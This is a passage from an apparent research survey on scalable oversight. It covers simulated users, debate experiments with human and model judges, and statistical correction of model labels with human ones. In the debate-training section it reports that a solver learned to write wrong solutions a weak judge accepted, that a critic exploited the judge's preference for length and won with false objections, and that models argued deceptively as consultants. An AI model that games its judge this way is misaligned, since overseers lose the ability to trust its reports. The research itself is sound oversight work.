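| Random guess | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the person's conversations | 40% |
| The person's own ratings of the same conversations | 69% |

Both results can be true because individual mistakes tend to cancel out over the 1,855 trials in the comparison, while even a weak preference for the better model adds up. GPT-4o was far more influenced than people by a model's position on the screen, but Kirk and colleagues had shuffled the positions, so this bias did not consistently favour any model. With a fixed order, it could have changed the ranking.

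A researcher could therefore have used the simulation to get most of the answer to which of the four models people like best, but not to find out whether a model has adapted to a particular person. That is a serious problem for work on personalisation, where researchers often test their methods only on simulated users. The human study was not especially expensive. Participants earned £12 an hour and took 52 minutes on average, so paying all 530 cost about £5,500 before fees.

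In a smaller experiment, simulated and human participants led to different conclusions about which method worked. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested two ways for a system to learn a user's style from the changes the user makes to its summaries. One shows the system the user's recent edits, and the other keeps a running list of preferences. With GPT-4o as the user, both methods beat a system that learned nothing. They did so after just one edited summary, then stopped improving. With human users, only the running list produced a significant improvement between the first summary and the last.

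The human result is also doubtful. Gröner and Chiou recruited 76 people but kept data from only 30, after excluding those who did not finish, rushed or left the first summary unchanged. Only eight of them used the running list, and they appeared to cut sentences instead of rewriting them, a possible sign of fatigue. The experiment scored each method by how little the user changed, so a tired user could make it look as if the system had learned. GPT-4o does not get tired, and its edited summaries for children were nearly twice as long as people's. The two experiments may therefore have measured different things, and finding out which method is better would require a larger human study.

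Models newer than GPT-4o still have trouble simulating people. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues that tested 45 models. Even the strong ones did not simulate groups of people reliably across datasets.

Training a model to act as a user may work better than prompting a general one. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compares the two approaches on 909 conversations in which people worked with an assistant on mathematics or documents and then rated it. The trained simulators' ratings followed the human ones more closely at every model size. An earlier test in the paper used a language model's estimates of what users would have said, so the 909 human ratings were needed to show that the advantage held for real people.

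## Debate experiments with human judges and with model judges

Unlike the simulated raters in AlpacaFarm and PRISM-X, which had to predict what people like, a judge in a debate has to cope with someone trying to talk them into a wrong answer. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems through debate and rewarding only the winner. They hoped this would let people supervise systems that know much more than they do.

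Judging a debate takes people a long time, so researchers have often used a language model as the judge instead. They can learn about human oversight from these experiments only if models and people respond to persuasion in similar ways.

### The debate game

Both systems see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements. The judge chooses the system that gave the most true and useful information. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge didn't have to think of the passport, because Alice had a reason to mention it. The debate can also stay short, because it follows a single line of argument and leaves out other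 points about Bali and Alaska.

The debate proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, honesty is the best strategy for winning a debate. Theorems about idealised judges cannot settle whether it is true, because that depends on how real people respond to arguments. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because one already believes its conclusion. They also expected human time to be scarce, so they planned to have a reward model judge most training debates.

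Their own experiment used a small image classifier as the judge instead of a person. The classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels, and it was right 59% of the time when the pixels were random. Then two search programs took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and the honest program won 89% of the time. With four pixels, the figure rose from 48% to 85%. In these games, the dishonest program had to name its digit in advance. When it could change its answer, the honest program won only 74% of the games with six pixels and 60% with four. The experiment shows that the game can favour honesty, but it did not test judges who can be flattered, bored or confused by an argument.

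### How researchers create a gap in knowledge

If a judge already knows the answer, a high score is not evidence that debate helps. In 2018 AI systems were still worse than people at most tasks, so Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge could not see. Researchers have mostly done this by hiding a text from the judge, though some have instead chosen subjects in which the judges are not experts.

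Ajeya Cotra described a general version of this design, called sandwiching, in 2021. The AI system sits between non-experts, who know less than it does, and experts, who can check the result. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, explain that the non-experts try to do the task reliably with the system's help, and the experts provide the standard for comparison. The design can save money because researchers need to pay only the non-experts if they use questions that experts have already answered.

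Bowman and colleagues tried sandwiching in 2022 with ordinary conversation instead of debate. People who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and were less optimistic. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly, possibly because longer conversations were about harder questions. Participants could also have done well by answering when they knew the answer and copying the model when they didn't. This strategy doesn't require people to be able to catch the model's mistakes, and it stops helping once the model can answer everything its users can.

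Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people through Prolific, gave them questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and told them that the model was usually right. Half of the participants read GPT-4's arguments for both answers before talking to it. Reading the arguments improved accuracy when GPT-4's own answer was wrong, but not overall. Anyone who always agreed with GPT-4 would have been right 75% of the time, so a useful oversight method has to produce higher accuracy than that. Deferring to the model doesn't help in most debate experiments, because one side always argues for the right answer and the other for a wrong one.

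### Experiments with human debaters

Parrish and colleagues published two debate experiments in 2022. People argued over questions from QuALITY, a collection of hard reading comprehension questions about long texts. The debates lasted one or two turns, and the judges also had 90 seconds to look at the text. The arguments did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy in either experiment.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) changed three things: they hid the story from the judge except for short quotations chosen by the debaters, let the judge ask questions, and let the debate continue until the judge was ready to decide. Their 19 participants at New York University included 12 undergraduates from the debate team and six of the researchers. Participants earned an hourly wage regardless of their score.

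For comparison, the team used consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half of the time. This is meant to resemble the worst case of RLHF, where a model learns to persuade its rater whether or not it is right. The team also tried GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants, but all the judges were people. The margins in the table come from the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval, where p is the share of correct verdicts and n the number of sessions:

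**margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)**

| Who argued | Sessions | Correct verdicts | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people (debate) | 154 | 84% | ±6 points |
| One person (consultancy) | 96 | 74% | ±9 points |
| GPT-4 on both sides (debate) | 87 | 78% | ±9 points |
| GPT-4 alone (consultancy) | 76 | 80% | ±9 points |

With human experts, debate did better than consultancy by about 10 points. The difference was barely statistically significant, with a confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. With GPT-4, there was no detectable difference.

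A more precise experiment would be expensive. An 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point difference would require about 256 debates and 256 consultancies. A debate takes three people and a consultancy two, so if each person spent an hour per session at $20 an hour (both figures are illustrative), the experiment would cost about $25,600. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 940 sessions of each kind and cost $94,000. Time was also a problem for Michael and colleagues, who averaged about 59 sessions a month and needed nearly a year to get from their first pilots to final results.

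The judges' mistakes suggest how debate might improve. In 46% of the debates with a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge had overlooked a clear argument, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round, before the debaters could answer each other's opening statements. In consultancies, the most common problem was that the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

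GPT-4 was a poor substitute for a dishonest human consultant. Dishonest humans fooled the judge 40% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges were less accurate when GPT-4 argued for the right answer. An experiment with only GPT-4 consultants would therefore have made consultancy look safer than it was with a skilled human deceiver.

### The same debates with human and model judges

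In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters and compared human judges with model judges. The questions again came from QuALITY, and the judges could not see the text. Software marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. The team recruited and trained 30 people, then kept 21 based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions.

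The judges made 6,476 judgements in more than 1,000 hours, or at least nine minutes per judgement. Only 953 of these came from the final test; the rest were used to train the judges and improve the procedure. Including that preparation, each final-test judgement took more than an hour of paid work. At an illustrative $20 an hour, each would cost $21, compared with $3 for nine minutes of work.

| Help for the judge | Human judges | Model judges |
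|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

If the 953 test judgements were spread evenly over the four versions of debate and consultancy tested with human judges, the margin of error for the 88% would be about four percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger because the human experiments used only 200 questions, so many questions were judged more than once.

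Debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both human and model judges. Consultancy raised it by 18 points for people but only 6 for models, so the model judges were much worse at resisting a single persuasive expert. A researcher using only model judges would have correctly concluded that debate works better than consultancy, but would have measured the difference as 22 points instead of 10.

Human judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who only read a finished transcript. This makes human experiments easier to run, since researchers can prepare debates in advance and show each one to several people. It also suggests that hiding the text is a more likely reason than the chance to ask questions for why Michael and colleagues were more successful than Parrish and colleagues.

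Model judges also let researchers test many more debaters. Khan and colleagues created 20 from four language models, partly by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. They ran a tournament of roughly 23,000 debates with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. At nine minutes per debate, collecting one human verdict on each would have taken about 3,500 hours.

The tournament and its follow-up tests addressed the worry that better debaters might simply be better at deception. The judge's accuracy rose with more persuasive debaters, because they improved more at arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one, but it fell with more persuasive consultants. Michael and colleagues found a similar pattern in their human experiment, where replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised the judges' accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy. But that experiment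 compared only two levels of skill, so the evidence for a steady trend comes from model judges.

### Debates about problems that the judge can see

When the judge cannot see the text, debate apparently helps by supplying evidence from someone with a reason to contradict the other side, and not just by supplying relevant quotations. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human consultants quoted more of the story per round than debaters did, but judges were less accurate with consultants than with debaters.

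It is less clear whether debate helps when the judge has all the information but is less capable than the debaters. In 2024 a team led by Zachary Kenton used weak models to judge stronger ones on a wide range of tasks. With people, the team would have had to find suitable non-experts for each subject. Carro and colleagues and other later researchers summarise its results by type of task:

- When the judge could not see the source text, debate beat consultancy.
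- On mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images, the advantage over consultancy was smaller.
- When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. It could even reduce accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

Kenton's team cautioned that access to a hidden text is only one kind of advantage a debater can have over a judge, and that a superhuman system would probably also reason better. They suggested that model judges might do badly because they were trained to answer questions directly rather than to judge debates.

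Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, investigated why debate helps some model judges and not others. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge received only the proposer's output. Debate raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no significant difference in the other two.

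In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. With OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the judge had done its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts when it heard only from the proposer, but in only 16–31% when a critic was involved. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a team could cheaply test both conditions before relying on a model judge.

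The critic's first statement accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) fits this finding because its strongest baseline, as Recchia and colleagues note, showed the judge a separate case for each answer, with no exchange between the two sides. Hearing both sides may matter more than hearing them respond to each other. If this also holds for human judges, they could read one criticism instead of a whole debate, which would make each judgement much cheaper.

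Elasky and colleagues also summarise a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, who measured how oversight changes as the overseen system gets stronger. They compared four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. For a given skill gap between the overseer and the system, debate had the highest success rate, but success declined in every game as the gap grew.

### Training with a model judge

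In all these experiments, the judges' verdicts were the final result. In the original proposal, the verdicts are used to train the debaters, which takes many more verdicts and requires on-policy feedback. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters this way at Google DeepMind, using mathematics problems, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A Gemini 2.5 Flash model played both the solver and a critic that argued the solution was wrong. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged each exchange eight times. If a training run used 100,000 debates (an illustrative figure), one human verdict on each would take about 15,000 hours at nine minutes per verdict and cost $300,000 at $20 an hour.

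Without a critic, the solver soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues considered it more important that accuracy with a critic then stayed close to its peak, because on tasks without known answers, nobody could tell when to stop training.

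The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every debate. The researchers fixed this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, but this sometimes left the critic too little room to explain a real error. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with false objections.

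Human judges might have different weaknesses from Flash Lite. A tired person might stop reading a long criticism, or assume that anything so detailed must be right. A model learns to exploit the weaknesses of whichever judge it is trained with, so a word limit chosen to protect Flash Lite may not protect human judges.

### Whether people and models make the same mistakes

Carro and colleagues tested people and models as judges of debates on ten scientific topics, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. In each debate, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another argued for a false one, without verified quotations. The researchers recruited about 690 people through Prolific and kept 507 after checks for attention and speed. Average pay ranged from £10.40 to £19.63 an hour, partly because the team raised it to get people to join live group discussions on time.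 Each person judged only one debate, so each additional judgement required another recruit. The models made more than 75,000 judgements.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% |

The changes for human judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The human result of 58% comes from 92 people, so it has a margin of error of 10 percentage points, and these judges may have done no better than chance. Their starting score was also unusually low, which left more room to improve.

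The way people changed their minds is stronger evidence that debate helped. In debate, 19 of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who started with the right answer abandoned it. In consultancy, 16 of the 39 who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one, but 18 of the 41 who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one. Average confidence in consultancy still rose from 57% to 73%, more than it did in debate.

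Most of the models probably knew the relevant facts from their training, so debate could add little to their knowledge. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers instructed some models to hold a false belief about the topic. Among people who really held such a belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% after the debate. Accuracy fell from 13% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 17% to 6% for GPT-5.2, but rose from 4% to 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, the models may simply have been following instructions. The researchers had asked them to argue from the assigned viewpoint but also to give it up if the debate provided strong reasons, and these instructions can conflict.

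Carro and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Rahman and colleagues, in which model judges with an assigned persona assessed claims about COVID-19 and climate change more accurately than either human judges or models without a persona. Whether models or people judge better thus seems to depend on the subject and on how researchers prompt the models.

Models and people also differ in how much a group improves on one judge. Carro and colleagues found that majority votes of three people were right 43% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Debate did not significantly improve majority votes among copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and seven copies did no better than three, probably because they make many of the same mistakes.

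These results make it risky to use model judges to predict how well debate would work with people. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, debate's advantage over consultancy was larger with model judges than with human judges. Carro and colleagues found no such advantage with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, although people had benefited from debate and not from consultancy. Because the errors went in opposite directions, researchers cannot apply a standard correction to results from model judges.

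Even if people and models judge debates equally accurately, different arguments may mislead them. Suppose a person and a model are each right in 76% of debates. Both will be wrong in about 6% of debates if their mistakes are unrelated, but in 24% if the same arguments fool them. A team could measure how often their mistakes overlap by having people and models judge the same finished transcripts. At nine minutes each, one human verdict on each of 500 transcripts would take 75 hours and cost $1,500 at $20 an hour, not counting the time needed to train the judges.

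## Correcting many model labels with a few human ones

A team can measure the right correction for its own experiment by having people label a random sample of the items the model judge has labelled. No standard correction works for every model judge.

Suppose a team wants to know how often people prefer model A's answers to model B's. In this made-up example, it has 20,200 pairs of answers and can afford human labels for 200 of them. A model judge labels every pair, which would cost about $22 at the price paid in the German hate-speech study. The true rate, which the team doesn't know, is 60%.

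The judge picks A in 66% of the pairs, perhaps because A writes longer answers. With 20,000 labels, the 95% confidence interval is narrow, from 65.3% to 66.7%, but it excludes the true rate. The 200 human labels don't have this bias, but their margin of error is about seven points.

The same problem occurs in real data. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, used six datasets from an annual machine translation competition, in which people had already scored the output of 11 to 17 systems. They drew repeated samples and estimated the difference in quality between two systems. When they relied on one language-model judge alone, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time.

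### How the correction works

Count a label as 1 if it picks A and 0 if it picks B. The team averages the judge's labels on the 20,000 pairs that people did not see. It then adds the average difference between the human label and the judge's label on the 200 pairs that have both:

**estimate = mean judge label + mean (human label − judge label)**

Suppose that on the 200 pairs, people picked A 63% of the time and the judge picked it 69% of the time. The difference is −6 points, so the estimate is 66% − 6 points = 60%. The judge picked A more often in the sample than elsewhere, which shows that the sample happened to contain too many pairs in which A did well.

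The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the judge's average is added once and subtracted once, so its bias cancels out on average. But the 200 pairs must be a random sample, or the difference measured on them may not hold for the rest. The correction also applies only to the average. In the hate-speech study, GPT-5.2's bias was concentrated in comments about border control, and correcting the overall rate would have left its labels on that topic as wrong as before.

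If N is the number of pairs that only the judge labelled and n is the number with both labels, the variance of the estimate is:

**variance = Var(judge label) / N + Var(human label − judge label) / n**

With 20,000 judge labels, the first term is close to zero. The second is small when the judge and the raters usually agree. With a poor judge, the difference between the judge's labels and the human labels can vary more than the human labels do. If the correlation between the two kinds of label were only 0.3, the correction would raise the standard error from 0.035 for the human labels alone to 0.040.

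The solution is to give the judge's labels a weight, w:

**estimate = mean human label + w × (mean judge label on the 20,000 pairs − mean judge label on the 200)**

With w = 0 the team ignores the judge, and with w = 1 it gets the first estimate back. When N is very large, the variance is:

**variance = (Var(human) − 2w × Cov(human, judge) + w² × Var(judge)) / n**

This is lowest when w equals the covariance divided by the variance of the judge's labels. Substituting that value gives:

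**lowest variance = Var(human) × (1 − r²) / n**

Here r is the correlation between human and judge labels. If r is 0.7 in the example, the best weight is about 0.72 and the estimate becomes 63% + 0.72 × (66% − 69%) = 60.8%. Gao, Sicilia and Shi point out that even a judge whose labels tend to be the opposite of the human ones can reduce the variance, because the formula squares r.

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang used essentially this method in 2018 to correct automatic scores for generated text, but the scores available then improved data efficiency by only about 10%. In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues gave the approach its current name, extended it to quantiles and regression coefficients, and tested it on data from fields such as astronomy, genomics and census analysis. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic introduced the adjustable weight in *PPI++* (2023),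 so that a bad judge would no longer make the estimate worse than one based on human labels alone. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) combines the weighting with Bayesian methods.

### How much 200 human labels are worth

Human labels alone would have a variance of Var(human) / n. With the best weight and unlimited judge labels, the correction therefore has the same effect as increasing the number of human labels to:

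**effective number of human labels = n / (1 − r²)**

For a true rate of 60% and 200 human labels, this gives:

| Correlation r | Agreement between judge and people, if both pick A 60% of the time | Effective human labels | Standard error | Human labels needed to match 200 uncorrected ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 200 | 0.035 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 66% | 220 | 0.033 | 182 |
| 0.5 | 76% | 267 | 0.030 | 150 |
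| 0.7 | 86% | 392 | 0.025 | 102 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 1,053 | 0.015 | 38 |

The share of human labels saved is r², where r is the correlation between the model labels and the human ones. A correlation of 0.7 almost doubles the value of each human label, but a correlation of 0.3 adds only 10%.

Preference comparisons usually fall in the upper half of the table. AlpacaFarm's simulated raters agreed with the human majority 65% of the time before the researchers added noise, and Google's labelling model agreed with confident raters on 78% of summary pairs. At those rates, 200 human labels combined with many model labels would give roughly the same precision as 215 to 285 human labels alone. A model judge can do better by reporting a probability instead of only a choice, because a human label then corrects a 55% guess differently from a 95% one.

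Whether the correction is worth the effort depends on the price of a human label. At r = 0.7 it adds the equivalent of 192 human labels, which would cost about $3,500 from the expert in the earlier example, who charges $18.33 per judgement. At 67 cents each they would cost $129, which might be less than the cost of a researcher's time to set up the judge.

The formulas also assume that the team knows the best weight, but in practice it has to estimate the weight from the same few human labels. Gao, Sicilia and Shi found in simulations that with few human labels, the standard significance test too often reported differences that did not exist. They recommend a permutation test, which is more reliable in small samples but less likely to detect a real difference.

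Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, handle small samples another way, by jointly estimating how often a model fails, how often the judge misses a failure, and how often it reports a false one. They use the human labels to set a plausible range for the judge's two error rates and keep the estimates within it. This can bias the result slightly but makes it less variable. The mean squared error was up to 9% lower than with other methods, and up to 30% lower when the researchers also grouped items by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest with few human labels.

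### The factor-of-two limit

The correlation tends to be low when researchers most want to save human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, correction can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

For example, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge that marks the answers is also right 90 times. In the most useful case, the judge rejects all ten wrong answers and ten correct ones. Then r² is 0.44, and each human label counts as 1.8 labels. If the judge instead misses five wrong answers and rejects five correct ones, it is still right 90 times, but each human label counts as only 1.25. As the model and the judge approach perfect accuracy together, the best case approaches a limit of 2.

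The proof makes several assumptions:

- Each output receives a score of 0 or 1, such as wrong or right.
- The judge agrees with the true score at least half the time, but no more often than the model scores 1.
- People label a random sample, with every item equally likely to be in it.
- The estimate must be unbiased, and the team has no further information about where the judge goes wrong.

In the running example, A's score is its 60% win rate, and a judge with r = 0.7 agrees with people about 86% of the time. The second assumption therefore fails, and a better judge could save more than half of the labels. The limit matters more when the model succeeds on almost every item, as in many safety tests. If 99% of a model's answers are safe, even a judge that classifies 98% of them correctly cannot save more than half of the human labels.

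Dorner and colleagues found that real savings were usually smaller than the limit. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, they used one model's answers as the answer key for another. The value of a true label more than doubled only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, where experts had compared chatbot answers, using GPT-4 as the judge nearly doubled the value of a true label for some models but never fully doubled it. Savings grew when the judge gave probabilities, but the value of a true label still less than doubled when the model being judged was stronger than the judge.

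Teams cannot avoid the problem by skipping the correction, because the judge marks a correct answer as a mistake whenever the model is right and the judge is wrong. If several models answer yes-or-no questions and each gets right everything the judge gets right, the best model receives the lowest score. Llama 3 70B, used as the judge, ranked the ten best models on MMLU badly out of order even though it was 79% accurate.

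This matters most for frontier systems, because the newest model is often better than any available judge and its outputs are the ones that need expensive experts. Using 100 expert judgements instead of 200 saves about $1,800, which is worthwhile, but a team that could afford only 20 still could not run the study.

A team can save more if judging a task is much easier than doing it, or if it has enough data to train a specialised judge. In an extension of the proof, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could raise the value of a human label up to fourfold. The mathematics also applies to human judges. A team can use crowdworkers as the cheap judge and experts for the correct labels, but the same limit applies if the crowdworkers are less accurate than the model.

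### Planning how many labels to buy

The formulas can also help a team decide, before a study begins, how many labels to buy. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) proposes a two-stage design in which a model rates every item and people rate a random subset. Kim criticises the common practice of checking a model's ratings against some human ratings and then discarding the human ones, which could have improved the final estimate.

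The researcher first works out how many human labels the study would need without a judge. If that target is T and the judge rates N items in total, Kim's variance formula gives:

**human labels needed = T × (1 − r²) / (1 − r² × T / N)**

Suppose a study needs the precision of 200 human labels and r² is 0.7 (a correlation of 0.84). It needs 65 human labels if the judge rates 2,000 items, 93 if the judge rates 400, and 60 even if judge ratings are unlimited. In the running example, r is 0.7, so r² is 0.49, and the team could get the same precision with 108 human labels and 2,000 judge labels. Increasing the judge labels to 20,000 would save only five more human labels.

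The researcher needs to estimate r² from a pilot, and small pilots are unreliable. If a 30-item pilot gives an r² of 0.7, the true value could plausibly be between about 0.47 and 0.85. If a team bought 65 labels expecting the precision of 200 human labels, but the true r² was 0.49, it would get the precision of only about 124.

Judges are also better at some kinds of item than others. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 criteria, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Teams can therefore save labels by sending people more of the items that the judge rates less accurately. In Kim's example, r² is 0.8 for half of 1,000 items and 0.3 for the other half. The best allocation uses 33 human labels for the first half and 61 for the second, a total of 94. Spreading the labels evenly would take about 101 for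 the same precision, so the saving is 7%. The largest saving Kim found was 12.9%. A bad allocation can waste far more labels than a good one saves. Labelling 150 items from the easy half and 45 from the hard half, 195 in total, gives the same precision as the best 94.

### Choosing which items people label

Uncertainty sampling sends people the items for which a model's predictions are least certain. A related method brought little benefit in the Atari experiments of 2017. Uncertainty sampling can also bias an estimate, because the judge's errors on the hardest items probably differ from its errors elsewhere. Researchers can correct for this if they choose items at random with known probabilities and weight each result by the inverse of its probability. A pair with a 5% chance of selection then counts four times as much as one with a 20% chance.

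When the goal is to train a policy, the human labels do not have to be representative, but uncertainty sampling still overlooks confident mistakes. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tries to find these by comparing a small labelling model with three stronger ones. Suppose the small model gives one answer in a pair a 95% chance of being preferred, while the stronger models give it 30% on average. The method gives this pair higher priority for checking than one where the small model gives 50%, whereas uncertainty sampling would choose the 50% pair. The method also favours people whose preferences the small model predicts badly.

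This is a form of routing, in which people label selected comparisons and a model labels the rest. Miranda and colleagues had taken the same approach in HyPER (2025). With human labels on 20% of comparisons, the policies trained by Ding and colleagues closed 75–86% of the gap in predicting preferences between policies trained only on model labels and policies trained entirely on correct labels. They also did better than policies trained with random or uncertainty sampling at the same budget. However, the training experiments used synthetic preferences from fictional characters, so the result does not reflect the mistakes and inconsistency of real raters.

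Other methods choose which outputs to compare. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) adapts the Swiss system from chess tournaments, which pairs players with similar scores in each round. Its version, Swiss InfoGain, picks the pairs whose outcome is hardest to predict. A comparison provides much more information when each output has a 50% chance of winning than when one has a 95% chance.

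In a test on 100 items with hidden quality scores and simulated raters, Swiss InfoGain needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairing with the Bradley-Terry model needed more than 17,500 to do better. This saves about 86% of the comparisons, or $2,500 if each comparison takes 30 seconds and raters are paid $20 an hour.

Real projects would probably save less. The simulation counts every comparison as equal work, but people may take longest over the close calls that the method selects most often. Raters must also finish each round before the software can choose the next pairs. The 100 items have only 4,950 possible pairings, so random pairing had to repeat each one several times to reach 17,500 comparisons. A language-model project usually has many prompts with a few answers each, so a tournament would have only those few answers to rank for each prompt.

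In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) study which kind of human label a team should buy. In their method, preference-calibrated active learning, two models each guess the correct value for an item. A person can then supply the true value or, for less money, say which guess is closer. Buying some preferences is worthwhile when the ratio of a true value's price to a preference's price is greater than the ratio of the information they provide. If a true value provides four times as much information, the team should buy some preferences once true values cost more than four times as much. The team always needs some true values too, because both guesses can be wrong in the same direction.

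The researchers applied the method to 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness. For the same budget, it gave narrower confidence intervals than buying only true ratings, and the intervals were still about as reliable as intended. The researchers did not collect preferences from people. They calculated which model's guess was closer to the human rating, so every preference was free of error. In their main result, they assumed that a rating cost 100 times as much as a preference. The real difference in price would probably be much smaller, because a person has to read the request in either case.

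### Training on corrected labels

The same correction can be part of training. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply it to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO calculates a loss, a number that is high when the policy favours the answer that lost the comparison. The corrected version is:

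**corrected loss = loss on the AI labels − mean (loss with AI label − loss with human label) on the doubly labelled pairs**

If the human labels cover answers from an older model, the method gives more weight to the pairs that the newer model would also be likely to produce. This could keep old feedback useful for longer, but only where the two models' answers overlap.

In the main experiments, the researchers took existing preference data and created "AI" labels by reversing 40% of the labels at random. They then restored the correct labels for 20% of the pairs. For dialogue, a model judge preferred the trained policy's answers to reference answers 55% of the time after ordinary training on the mixed labels, 67% after corrected training and 68% after training on all the correct labels. Corrected training therefore closed 92% of the gap between training on the mixed labels and training on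 all the correct ones.

Real judges do not err at random like this. In a more realistic test, a small language model supplied the AI labels and a larger one stood in for the human. The two agreed on 62% of pairs, and the correction closed only 60% of the gap. The larger model also judged the final policies, so no person took part.

It is also unclear how much the AI labels contributed in the main experiments. Labels with 40% random reversals have a correlation of only 0.2 with the correct ones when the choices are evenly split. They would raise the value of the human labels by just 4% under the effective-sample formula, which is only a rough guide to training because it is meant for estimating an average. The researchers compared their method with training on the mixed labels and on all the correct labels, but not with training on the 20% of correct labels alone. The simplest explanation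 for much of the gain may be that the correction stopped the bad labels from doing harm.

### When the human labels are wrong

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. If people share the judge's bias, the average difference between the human labels and the judge's doesn't show it, so the correction leaves it in place.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes the effects of removing a judge's preference for long answers. This helped on a test whose human labels did not favour length. On a collection of machine-written summaries, it made the judge worse at finding the ones people had rated best, because longer summaries also had higher human scores, with a correlation of 0.79. The scores alone cannot show whether the longer summaries were better or the raters were also impressed by length.

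Suppose that in the running example, people who checked every answer would pick A 54% of the time, while the hurried raters the team hired pick it 60% of the time. With 200 hurried labels alone, the 95% confidence interval would typically be about 53% to 67%, which includes 54%. Adding a judge at r = 0.7 would shrink the interval to about 55% to 65%, which excludes 54%, so the correction would make the team more confident in a wrong estimate.

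The team could spend the saving on better labels instead of a narrower interval. At r = 0.7, about 102 human labels combined with the judge's labels give the same precision as 200 human labels alone, so raters could spend almost twice as long on each pair for the same money. If even careful experts cannot judge a task reliably, the extra time may not help, and the team would have no trustworthy labels to correct the judge with.

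## Theory in place of experiments

Theoretical work can start without any human labels, whereas correcting a model judge takes at least a few trustworthy ones. A researcher describes a training method, works out on paper what could go wrong, and pays for an experiment only if the method passes this check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded in 2021, looks for plausible ways a method could fail. Theorists who study debate try to prove how few human judgements a method needs.

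### Looking for a story in which the method fails

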